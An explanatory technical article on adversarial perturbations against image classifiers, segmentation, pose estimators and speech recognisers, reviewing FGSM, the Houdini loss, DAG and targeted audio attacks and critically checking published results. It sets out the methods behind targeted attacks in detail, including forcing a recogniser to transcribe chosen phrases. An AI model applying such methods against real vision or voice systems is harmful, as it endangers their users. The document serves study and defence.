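# Adversarial perturbations in speech and image recognition, and why people are not fooled the same way

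## What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes and adds to an input to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a frame from a car's camera or a recording of speech, and the changed version is called an adversarial example. A model that handled the original correctly may detect an object that is not there or transcribe words that nobody spoke, often with high confidence, while a person usually still sees or hears what was in the original. Adversarial examples matter to computer security because people could use them on purpose, and to the study of perception because artificial networks and humans seem to respond to them differently.

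In security, the usual name is "evasion". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for attacks on a finished model, as opposed to "poisoning", where the attacker tampers with the model's training. Evasion is older than today's neural networks. NIST traces it to a 1988 theoretical paper and to 2004 work on spam filters, which spammers could defeat by rewording their messages. In 2013, researchers discovered that the best image-recognition networks of the day had the same weakness, and that the changes could be too small to see.

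### Scores and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A sound recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second. An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's list of numbers and returns one score for each possible class, such as dog, truck or ostrich. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

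The model computes its scores from the input using weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts. Training uses a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. It also uses the gradient of that loss, a list that gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For the small picture above, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. Backpropagation, the standard routine for training networks, can compute either gradient just as easily, so anyone who can train a network already has most of the software needed to attack one.

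### How the effect came to light

A network that recognises objects well should tolerate tiny changes to a picture, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this expectation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value valid. They could not compute the exact answer for a deep network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. L-BFGS minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss measured against the wrong label, and they searched over the weighting for a small change that still worked.

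It worked on every sample they tried, in every network. They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled them "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The size of an adversarial perturbation does not by itself explain the damage it does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. NIST credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently developing the same kind of gradient-based attack in the same year.

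The L-BFGS search was slow because it ran a full optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

### The attacker's problem and the fast gradient sign method

Write x for the input, y for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation and ℓ for the loss. The attacker wants to

maximise ℓ(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

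The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) sets out the problem in this form before extending it to speech and road scenes. The earlier search fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, whereas this one looks for the change within the budget that most degrades the model's output.

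The double bars stand for a way of measuring size, and two are common. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the list. A limit of 8/255 under this norm lets every colour value move at once, each by up to eight steps out of 255 in either direction. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit caps the combined change, so an attacker can make tiny changes across the whole picture or larger ones to a few pixels. Neither norm measures what people notice. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that nobody would notice, while a small bright blot may produce a smaller one and catch the eye immediately.

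The loss of a deep network is a complicated function, but over a short enough distance a straight-line approximation may serve. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, with one entry gᵢ for each input. Then

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ limit each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. Together these choices make up the fast gradient sign method, often shortened to FGSM:

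adversarial example = x + ε · sign(g).

With the sign method, the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An L2 limit instead caps the length of the whole perturbation at ε, and the predicted rise is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. Each input then changes in proportion to its gradient entry, whereas the sign method changes every input by the full ε, however small its entry.

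A toy case shows why so small a step can do so much. Take a model with a single score, the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, about 0.031. One such change moves the score by 0.00031, which is next to nothing. But if the attacker gives every change the same sign as its weight, all the contributions push the same way:

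3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned change and the random change are the same size under both norms, but the aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far. If the original score is 0.5 and the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the original input gets a probability of 62%. Random noise typically shifts this by less than half a percentage point. The aligned change, with its signs reversed to lower the score, reduces the probability to 39% and flips the model's answer.

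Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the score by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as the small one. With weights of the same size, the aligned shift would be 49 times as large, about 47, and the random shift only seven times as large, about 0.12.

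Real networks proved almost as easy to disrupt. In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, [labelled a photograph of a panda correctly and then called it a gibbon](#) after a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes that large are visible, and they did not claim otherwise. They argued that people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank paper.

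For a linear model, the single step is the best possible attack. For a deep network, it works only as well as the straight-line approximation of the network. Later attacks usually take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming the total change back to the budget. The common version is projected gradient descent (PGD). Goodfellow's explanation that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images lie across many separate linear pieces of a network's function, contrary to what the explanation assumes.

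### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand, as with the ostriches, and lowers the loss for that answer. Targeted attacks are generally harder and show more control. For example, they can make a speech recogniser turn a sentence into a command the attacker chose, rather than just garble it.

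In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can therefore compute the exact gradient. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to send the model inputs and see the scores it returns. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the scores change, although the simplest version needs a separate query for each of the thousands of values in the input. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's design but not its weights.

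The other black-box route is transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a model you own and then trying it on one you don't. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network every time produced an error rate of only 5.9% in the second, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that strength still caused just 2.7%. For a network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half of the data as the first, the same enlargement raised the error rate from 26.2% to 98%. How well transfer works therefore depends heavily on the size of the perturbation and on how much the two models have in common.

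Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement with respect to the pixels of a photograph, so experimenters show people adversarial images made using models. Every such experiment therefore tests whether the images transfer from models to people. If the images don't fool people, the fair comparison is with a failed transfer between two models, not with the near-total success of a white-box attack.

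### Perturbed photographs, fooling images and altered objects

Definitions differ on whether they refer to human perception. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require an adversarial example to resemble a valid input to a human. That suits a security review, but an experiment on people should test part of this rather than assume it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, avoid the assumption by using a definition based on the size of the change and the model's error. They note that people can still detect changes within a per-pixel limit, ε, though a suitable limit keeps most of what identifies the original object intact.

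Many discussions conflate adversarial perturbations with fooling images, which do not start from a photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term and produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly alters images and keeps whichever version scores highest for some class. Starting from pixel noise, the algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce patterns that looked nothing like digits to a person but that a digit-reading network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with pixel noise. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was about 22%, though 45 classes still passed 99%. When the algorithm built its images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

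Those patterned images often contained some features of the object the network named. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues observed that people who already know the label can often see why the network chose it. A viewer given a list of possible labels might therefore guess the network's label without mistaking the picture for a real starfish.

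Another group consists of altered physical objects, such as stop signs, eyeglasses, a 3D-printed turtle and printed patches. Wiyatno and colleagues cover these in a separate chapter. The attacker controls the object but not the pixels that reach the model. Distance, angle and light also change those pixels, so the alteration has to be strong enough to work despite these changes, and it is often plainly visible. It succeeds if passers-by take it for graffiti or decoration.

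Studies of people have used all of these. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an influential set of experiments by Zhou and Firestone in 2019 used pictures ranging from synthetic shapes and textures to images with conspicuous alterations, and that viewers could make an educated guess about how someone else would answer. Such results are weak evidence about whether a change of a few brightness steps, spread over an ordinary photograph, affects what people see.

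### Speech and road scenes

An image classifier outputs one label per image, but speech recognisers and cars' vision systems produce long, structured outputs, which changes both the attack and how its success is measured.

A typical speech recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, each perhaps a fortieth of a second long, and computes how much energy each slice holds at each frequency. Together these measurements form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. In one common design, the network then gives, for each slice, a probability for each letter of the alphabet and for a "blank" that stands for no letter. A decoder searches for the most probable transcript, merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks, so that h, h, e, l, blank, l, o becomes "hello". The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate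 (WER), which is the number of words the system got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions), divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn left at the light" and the system returns "turn left that light", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, a WER of 40%. The WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

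Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The share of correct pixels is a poor measure of quality because road and sky fill most of the frame. In an image of a million pixels, missing a pedestrian of 1,000 pixels lowers accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. Intersection over union corrects for this by dividing, for each class, the number of pixels that carry the label in both the system's output and the correct answer by the number that carry it in either. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the system marks 800, of which 600 are right, the score is 600/1,200, or 0.5. The mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages these scores over the classes, so pedestrians count as much as road.

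WER and mIoU are hard to use directly in a gradient-based attack. A tiny change to the sound or picture usually changes no word or pixel label, so the score stays flat until one of them flips, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Researchers call a measure like these, by which people finally judge a system, the task loss. To train or attack a model, they normally replace it with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Cisse and colleagues objected that, for speech and segmentation, nobody had shown that increasing the usual surrogates also increases the task loss, and they designed their attack to address this problem.

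## The Bar-Ilan and Facebook attack on road scenes, body poses and speech

In 2017, Moustapha Cisse and Natalia Neverova of Facebook AI Research and Yossi Adi and Joseph Keshet of Bar-Ilan University in Israel designed Houdini, a loss function for attackers. They used it against a network that labels street scenes, a network that finds people's joints in photographs, and a speech recogniser. Houdini changes only the loss that supplies the gradient, so it works with the fast gradient sign method or any other gradient-based method.

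### Why the final scores give an attacker no direction

The word error rate (WER) stays flat and then jumps because a recogniser returns only its highest-scoring transcript, although the scores change smoothly with the input. Suppose the correct transcript scores 7.0 and a wrong one 6.2. A perturbation that changes these scores to 6.7 and 6.5 narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, but the system still returns the correct transcript, so the WER does not change.

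The effect of a wrong pixel on the mean intersection over union (mIoU) also depends on how many pixels its class has. Missing 100 pixels hardly changes the score of a road of 500,000 pixels, but it lowers the score of a pedestrian of 1,000 pixels from 1 to 0.9. Segmentation networks usually train on a plain sum of per-pixel penalties, which gives those 100 pixels the same weight in both cases.

A pose estimator produces a heatmap for each joint, which scores every location in the picture, and places the joint at the peak. The usual measure, PCKh, is the percentage of keypoints (joints and similar landmarks) that land within half a head's length of the right spot. If the head is 40 pixels long, a wrist placed within 20 pixels of the right spot counts as fully correct, and all larger errors count as equally wrong. Moving the peak by a pixel therefore almost never changes the score.

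Keshet had worked on this problem before, when training models. One earlier method, direct loss minimisation, minimises the task loss directly, but each step needs a second decoding that takes more computation, and the results depend heavily on a setting that is hard to choose. Another, the probit loss, adds random noise to all of a network's weights, decodes the input with the noisy network, and averages the task loss over many repetitions. The average is smooth because a slight change to the input slightly changes the share of noisy networks that make errors. The probit loss also has a proven link to the task loss, but it needs hundreds to thousands of decodings per step. Houdini also uses random noise, but applies it to a single number instead of all the weights.

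### The Houdini loss

From here on, g(x, y) stands for the score a network gives to a whole output y when its input is x, and no longer for a gradient. Write ŷ for the output with the highest score, which the system returns, and ℓ(ŷ, y) for the task loss between that output and the correct one, for example its WER. Cisse and colleagues define Houdini as

P[γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)] · ℓ(ŷ, y),

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The first factor is the probability that this noise exceeds the correct output's lead over the returned one. The second is the task loss.

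Suppose a wrong transcript leads the correct one by 0.5 and contains two errors in five words, a task loss of 0.4. The score difference is −0.5, and a standard normal number exceeds −0.5 with probability 0.691, so

0.691 × 0.4 ≈ 0.277.

If the wrong transcript's lead grows to 2, the probability rises to 0.977 and the Houdini loss to 0.391. The loss rises because the network now favors the wrong transcript more strongly, even though the transcript and its WER have not changed.

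The probability in Houdini cannot exceed one, so Houdini never exceeds the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the wrong output's lead grows. This lower bound is useful to an attacker trying to raise the task loss, because the task loss is always at least as large as Houdini. The training losses commonly used for speech and segmentation do not guarantee this. The task loss is also at most twice Houdini, because the returned output has the highest score by definition, so the correct output never leads it and the probability is never below one half.

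The gradient has a short formula. With d for the difference g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ), the slope of the loss with respect to the wrong output's score is

(1/√(2π)) · e^(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y).

In the example, the slope of the loss with respect to the wrong transcript's score is 0.399 × 0.882 × 0.4 ≈ 0.141, so raising that score by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.014. The slope for the correct output's score is the same number with a minus sign, and the slope for every other possible output is zero. Backpropagation carries the two nonzero slopes back to the pixels or sound values. Each step needs one decoding, as with an ordinary training loss.

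In a targeted attack, y becomes the output the attacker wants, and the attacker lowers Houdini instead of raising it. The task loss starts well above zero because the system's output differs from the target. Since the task loss is at most twice Houdini, driving Houdini to zero also drives the task loss to zero, so the system's output must match the target.

### Starting from a correct answer

An untargeted attack usually begins with an input that the system handles correctly. Then ŷ and y are the same, so the task loss, Houdini and Houdini's gradient are all zero. Taken literally, the formula gives the attacker no gradient to follow, which was also the problem with the WER.

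Cisse and colleagues get around this by comparing the correct output with another, such as the one with the second-highest score. For poses, they use the highest-scoring location more than half a head's length from the joint's true position, which builds the scoring rule into the attack. For speech, they use the phrase "Forty Two" for every recording. If the other output scores 0.5 below the correct one and has a task loss of 0.4, the probability is 0.309 and Houdini is about 0.123. The slope is still 0.141, so the attack can start.

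The substitution weakens the guarantee, because Houdini is now a lower bound on the loss the system would incur if it returned the rival, and not necessarily on the loss it currently incurs. The symbol for the alternative output also changes, from y in the general description to ŷ in the pose and speech experiments. In comments published online by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the notation confusing and in places contradictory.

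The formula has another consequence, which the paper does not discuss. Written out for the input, Houdini's gradient is

(1/√(2π)) · e^(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [∇g(x, ŷ) − ∇g(x, y)],

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the input. Everything in front of the bracket is one positive number. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry, and a step of fixed length keeps only the direction, so with a single pair of outputs that number drops out. The attack then simply raises the rival's score and lowers the correct output's score. The task loss affects it only through the choice of rival. It can do more when an attack adds up many pairs, such as one per joint, since each pair may then carry its own weight. "Tailored to the task loss" is a fair description of the definition, but somewhat generous as a description of a step against a whole transcript.

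### Road scenes

Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, a segmentation network, with full access to its weights. They used images from the validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with a class label for every pixel. For comparison, they ran the same kind of attack with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the loss used in training. For each pixel, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

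The researchers measured the size of each change by its "perceptibility", the root-mean-square difference between the original and altered pixel values. Despite its name, this measure doesn't account for where in the picture a change falls or whether anyone would notice it there. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. SSIM tracks human judgements of image quality better, but it is still a formula and doesn't directly test whether people notice a change.

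The attack with Houdini halved the network's mIoU at a perceptibility of 0.0026, while the attack with the training loss needed 0.0037, about 40% more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the earlier work the measure comes from, both averages are smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture as such a file would round some of the changes away.

In the targeted attacks, Cisse and colleagues took two Cityscapes photographs and altered one so that the network returned the street layout of the other. A car using that network would then receive a map of the wrong street. They also made the network trace the shape of a minion, a cartoon character from the *Despicable Me* films, across a street scene, which shows that an attacker can do more than make the network confuse one plausible scene with another. The paper shows the minion only as an illustration,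 so the success rate for such arbitrary shapes is unknown.

Forcing the network to produce a chosen output takes a larger change to the image than disrupting its output. When the targeted attacks stopped, perceptibility was 0.0392, about ten brightness steps and 15 times the level needed to halve the mIoU. Cisse and colleagues describe the changes in their examples as small or barely noticeable, but they did not test whether viewers noticed them. Their attacker also sets every pixel of the digital image just before the network processes it, which is much more control than someone with a sticker and a road sign has.

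### Body poses

The pose attack shows most clearly how a training loss can misdirect an attack. The target was a stacked Hourglass network, then among the best pose estimators for single people. The test set was 3,000 validation images from MPII, a collection of photographs with labelled joints. Each step moved the image a fixed distance of 0.1 along the gradient.

The network placed 89.4% of keypoints correctly before the attack and 0.57% after 100 steps with Houdini. After 100 steps with the network's training loss, the mean squared error (MSE) between its heatmaps and the ideal ones, it still placed 24.12% correctly. In an earlier version of the paper (July 2017), Cisse and colleagues report that even 300 steps with the MSE did not lower the score as far as Houdini did.

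A simple example suggests why. Suppose a heatmap should have a peak of height 1 at the left wrist. Raising that peak to 2 increases the squared error, but the peak stays in place, so the joint still counts as correct. Houdini's gradient instead lowers the score at the true position and raises it at the highest-scoring location outside the permitted distance, the changes needed to move the peak and make the joint count as incorrect.

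In one picture from the July version, PCKh fell from 81.25% to 0 in 55 steps, with a perceptibility of 0.0063. Despite such low scores, the altered poses often looked plausible. The network mixed up left and right limbs, placed joints imprecisely or combined the joints of several people, all mistakes that pose estimators also make on unaltered photographs. Under PCKh, a swapped pair of wrists counts as two complete failures, but someone who only wanted to know whether the person was standing might still get the right answer from such an output.

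Given two photographs, the targeted version makes the network report each one's pose when it receives the other. It worked even between a standing person and one lying down. These examples are much less subtle, however. The four published ones took between 435 and 1,000 steps and have listed perceptibilities of 0.016, 0.145, 0.210 and 0.211. On the scale used for the road scenes, 0.21 would be more than 50 brightness levels. That is hard to reconcile with the caption's word "imperceptible" or with the examples' SSIM values of 0.98 or higher, so the figures may be on another scale.

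### Less perceptible "in all cases"?

According to the published paper's abstract, attacks with Houdini succeed more often than attacks with the training losses in all cases, and with a less perceptible perturbation. Readers can check this for the two image tasks in the tables. The pose figures below come from the July version because the published version omits that table. "Half" means the point where the attack had halved the mIoU, or reached 50% for the keypoints. "Limit" means that the attack had stopped making progress or had run for 300 steps. Lower perceptibility and higher SSIM are better for the attacker.

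| Attack | Point | Perceptibility, training loss | Perceptibility, Houdini | SSIM, training loss | SSIM, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes, untargeted | Half | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.9989 | 0.9995 |
| Road scenes, untargeted | Limit | 0.0117 | 0.0095 | 0.9950 | 0.9959 |
| Road scenes, targeted | Half | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.9972 | 0.9975 |
| Road scenes, targeted | Limit | 0.0389 | 0.0392 | 0.9935 | 0.9937 |
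| Poses, untargeted | Half | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.9986 | 0.9990 |
| Poses, untargeted | Limit | 0.0093 | 0.0048 | 0.9954 | 0.9987 |
| Poses, targeted | Half | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.9984 | 0.9982 |
| Poses, targeted | Limit | 0.0089 | 0.0079 | 0.9959 | 0.9965 |

Houdini does better in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions are both targeted attacks. On road scenes at the limit, its perturbation is slightly larger than that of the training loss, and on poses at the halfway point, its SSIM is slightly lower. The abstract's "in all cases" is therefore wrong, but these gaps are tiny, and without a measure of spread nobody can tell whether they are due to chance.

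The rows for the limit are weaker evidence because the table does not give the mIoU or PCKh at which each attack stopped, and an attack that did more damage would naturally have made a larger change. The halfway rows are better evidence because they hold the damage constant, and they show clear gains only for both road-scene attacks and the untargeted pose attack.

Two NIPS reviewers who read the submitted version were lukewarm about the image results. One thought the two losses performed about equally, and the other saw no great difference on images but a clear one on speech. Both rated the paper marginally above the acceptance threshold. The drop on poses, to 0.57% against 24.12%, is stronger evidence than anything in the table.

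### The training loss as a weapon

A few months before the Houdini paper, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) published an attack on segmentation called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. DAG gives each pixel a wrong label, by shuffling the class names at random for each image, and then works with the network's raw class scores. At each step it raises the score of the assigned wrong class and lowers the score of the right one, but only at pixels that the network still labels correctly. Cisse and colleagues dismiss DAG in the Houdini paper as using the same loss that trained the network, which is inaccurate.

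This is close to what Houdini's gradient does with one correct output and one rival. The main difference is the weighting. DAG gives every pixel that is still correct the same weight, while Houdini weights by the task loss and by the factor e^(−d²/2), which is larger when the two outputs' scores are closer.

On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Xie and colleagues used DAG to reduce the mIoU of one network from 65.49% to 4.09%, in about 54 steps on average. The perceptibility of the perturbations, measured much as in the Houdini paper, was 0.0029 for that network. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations before adding them, the mIoU stayed at 65.47%, so the damage came from the pattern and not from the amount of change. Houdini had only halved the mIoU at a perceptibility of 0.0026, and these results do not show which attack is stronger,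 because the networks and the photographs were different and DAG left background pixels alone. The Houdini paper does not compare the two attacks directly.

Street scenes seem to be harder for DAG, which was originally meant to stop only when every pixel was misclassified. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that attacks on datasets such as Cityscapes rarely reach that point even in hundreds of steps, and that the code Xie and colleagues released stops when 99% of pixels are misclassified.

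Croce, Singh and Hein later argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) that the usual training loss misdirects attacks on segmentation. This loss, cross-entropy, is the same as the NLL, and for each pixel it grows without limit as p, the probability of the correct class, approaches zero. The attack therefore keeps working on pixels that are already wrong instead of turning to those that are still right. With only two classes, a pixel's contribution to the gradient of the scores is proportional to 1 − p. A pixel the network already has wrong, with p at 0.01, contributes about ten times as much as a pixel it has firmly right, with p at 0.9, even though only the second still has a correct label to flip.

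For some years this misled researchers, who attacked segmentation models with the plain training loss, saw them hold up fairly well, and concluded that segmentation was inherently more robust than classification. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *TsallisPGD* that this belief was mistaken and came from weak attacks. Their attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q) and raises q from −2 to 1 as it runs. When q is −1, a pixel with p at 0.9 keeps 81% of its gradient, and one with p at 0.01 keeps a ten-thousandth.

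They compared this with five other attacks, running each for 300 iterations. On a Cityscapes network with an mIoU of 68.6% and a budget of a quarter of one brightness step, cross-entropy reduced the mIoU to 12.9%, their method to 5.6%, and a variant that limits the influence of pixels already misclassified to 5.0%. At one full brightness step, even cross-entropy reduced it to 1%, so the choice of loss hardly matters against an undefended network at that budget. It matters more when the network has been trained on perturbed images. On one such network for PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 12 brightness steps, cross-entropy left 53.1% of pixels correct and the method of Matyasko and colleagues left 30.7%.

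Houdini was not among the attacks they tested. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) lists it as an early loss designed for attack rather than training, then turns to the methods now in use. Houdini's general point, that the loss used to train a segmentation network works poorly for attacking it, has held up well. But researchers have mostly acted on that by changing how much each pixel counts, which is closer to DAG. A variant from Croce, Singh and Hein may be the closest relative of Houdini's other idea, aiming at the final measure. It balances the loss to lower the mIoU in particular, and it achieved the lowest mIoU in most of their tests.

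### Speech

For speech, Cisse and colleagues trained a recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2. It had two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers that process the recording in both directions, and a final layer that outputs characters. Its input was a spectrogram computed from 25-millisecond slices of the recording. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, it had a WER of 12% and a character error rate (CER) of 1.5%. They described their attack on it as the first successful one on a deep speech recogniser.

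The baseline was again the training loss, here connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Many sequences of letters and blanks collapse into the same transcript. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the correct transcript and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. The forward-backward algorithm computes this sum without listing the sequences. Houdini requires two such sums, one for the correct transcript and one for "Forty Two".

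They attacked all 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set, at four budgets under the L∞ norm. The published results are:

| Budget ε | WER, CTC | WER, Houdini | CER, CTC | CER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

Houdini did more damage than the CTC attack at every budget, and its advantage was greatest at the smallest budget. At a budget of 0.05, Houdini produced a WER 2.3 times that of the CTC attack. The recogniser's WER was 12% without an attack, so Houdini added 34.5 percentage points and CTC added 8. Houdini at a budget of 0.1 did about as much damage as CTC at 0.3.

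The speech comparison gives both attacks the same perturbation budget, so it shows that Houdini is more successful but doesn't test the claim that its changes are less perceptible. It also doesn't show why Houdini does better. The CTC attack only makes the correct transcript less likely, while the Houdini attack also makes a particular wrong one more likely. The paper doesn't test a CTC attack that also targets "Forty Two", which would have shown how much of the gain came from having a target and how much from the form of the Houdini loss.

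It is also unclear how audible these perturbations are. The perturbation budgets have no physical unit, so they can't be converted into loudness. In the paper's listening test, people could barely tell the altered clips from the originals, but a NIPS reviewer who played the audio files heard a buzzing and suspected that it came from the step that turns a spectrogram back into sound.

The character error rates look low beside the word error rates. An English word and the space after it take up five or six characters, so a CER of 12% means about 65 wrong characters per 100 words, which seems too few to produce 96 word errors. Many errors that split or join words could explain this, since one misplaced space spoils two words, but the paper's sample transcript, in which "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" became "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", does not look like that. Whatever the reason,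 the discrepancy applies to both attacks and does not change their order.

Cisse and colleagues also tried the older probit loss at the 0.05 perturbation limit, averaging over 20 noisy copies of the network, which took 20 times as much computation. It produced a character error rate of 5.97%, compared with 4.5% for Houdini. However, it seemed to add white noise to the recordings, and listeners could identify every altered recording.

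Targeted attacks on speech mostly failed. They altered a recording in steps, each starting from the previous result, to move the transcription towards a chosen sentence. When that sentence sounded quite different from the original, the recogniser made mistakes, but its output did not necessarily get closer to the target. It did get closer when the two sounded similar. An attempt to turn the Francis Xavier recording into "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which has three word errors against a five-word target. A second attempt aimed at "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" and produced "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser", a WER of 125% against its target. Neither result was accurate enough to be useful for sending a hidden command to a voice assistant, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder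 on speech than on images.

In the last experiment, a black-box attack, the researchers played clips aloud to an Android phone running Google Voice and noted what it transcribed. The paper prints two examples. In the first, the word error rate works out at about 12% for the original recording and 65% for the altered one, and in the second at 20% and 80%. In an altered clip, "Her bearing was graceful and animated" was transcribed as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The perturbations appear to have remained effective after being played through a loudspeaker into a room and picked up by a microphone.

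Two sentences are only anecdotal evidence, though. Cisse and colleagues do not report how many clips they played or how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. They also did not test the phone with a recording that had random noise of the same strength. If the altered clips had the buzz that the reviewer heard, some of Google Voice's errors may have come from poor sound quality, which would affect any recogniser, rather than from the transfer of a pattern computed on another model.

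## Later attacks on speech recognition

The targeted attacks on speech in the Houdini paper mostly failed. Six months after it appeared, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, could make a recogniser return any sentence they chose. They needed full access to the recogniser and a separate computation for every recording. They also had to feed the sound file directly into the recogniser, rather than play it aloud in a room and record it with a microphone. Much of the later work is an attempt to remove one or more of these requirements.

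Speech recognition is harder to attack than image recognition. A speech recognizer outputs a sequence instead of a single label, the sound arrives over time, rooms distort it, and people easily hear some very faint changes.

### Imposing a chosen phrase

To make a system transcribe a chosen phrase, the attacker has to get the right output for every slice of sound at once. The attacker also has to choose when each letter occurs. In a one-second clip meant to be transcribed as "no", the n and the o could fall in many different slices, with blanks and repeats around them, and some of these arrangements fit the original recording much better than others.

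Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the CTC loss, which covers all possible arrangements, so they did not have to choose one in advance. They lowered this loss for the target phrase by following the gradient back through the network and its preprocessing to the individual sound samples. They adjusted the whole clip together for up to 5,000 steps and tightened the limit on the perturbation's loudness each time they found one that worked. The attack was white-box, against Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, and tried ten wrong target phrases on each. All 1,000 attempts produced the exact target phrase.

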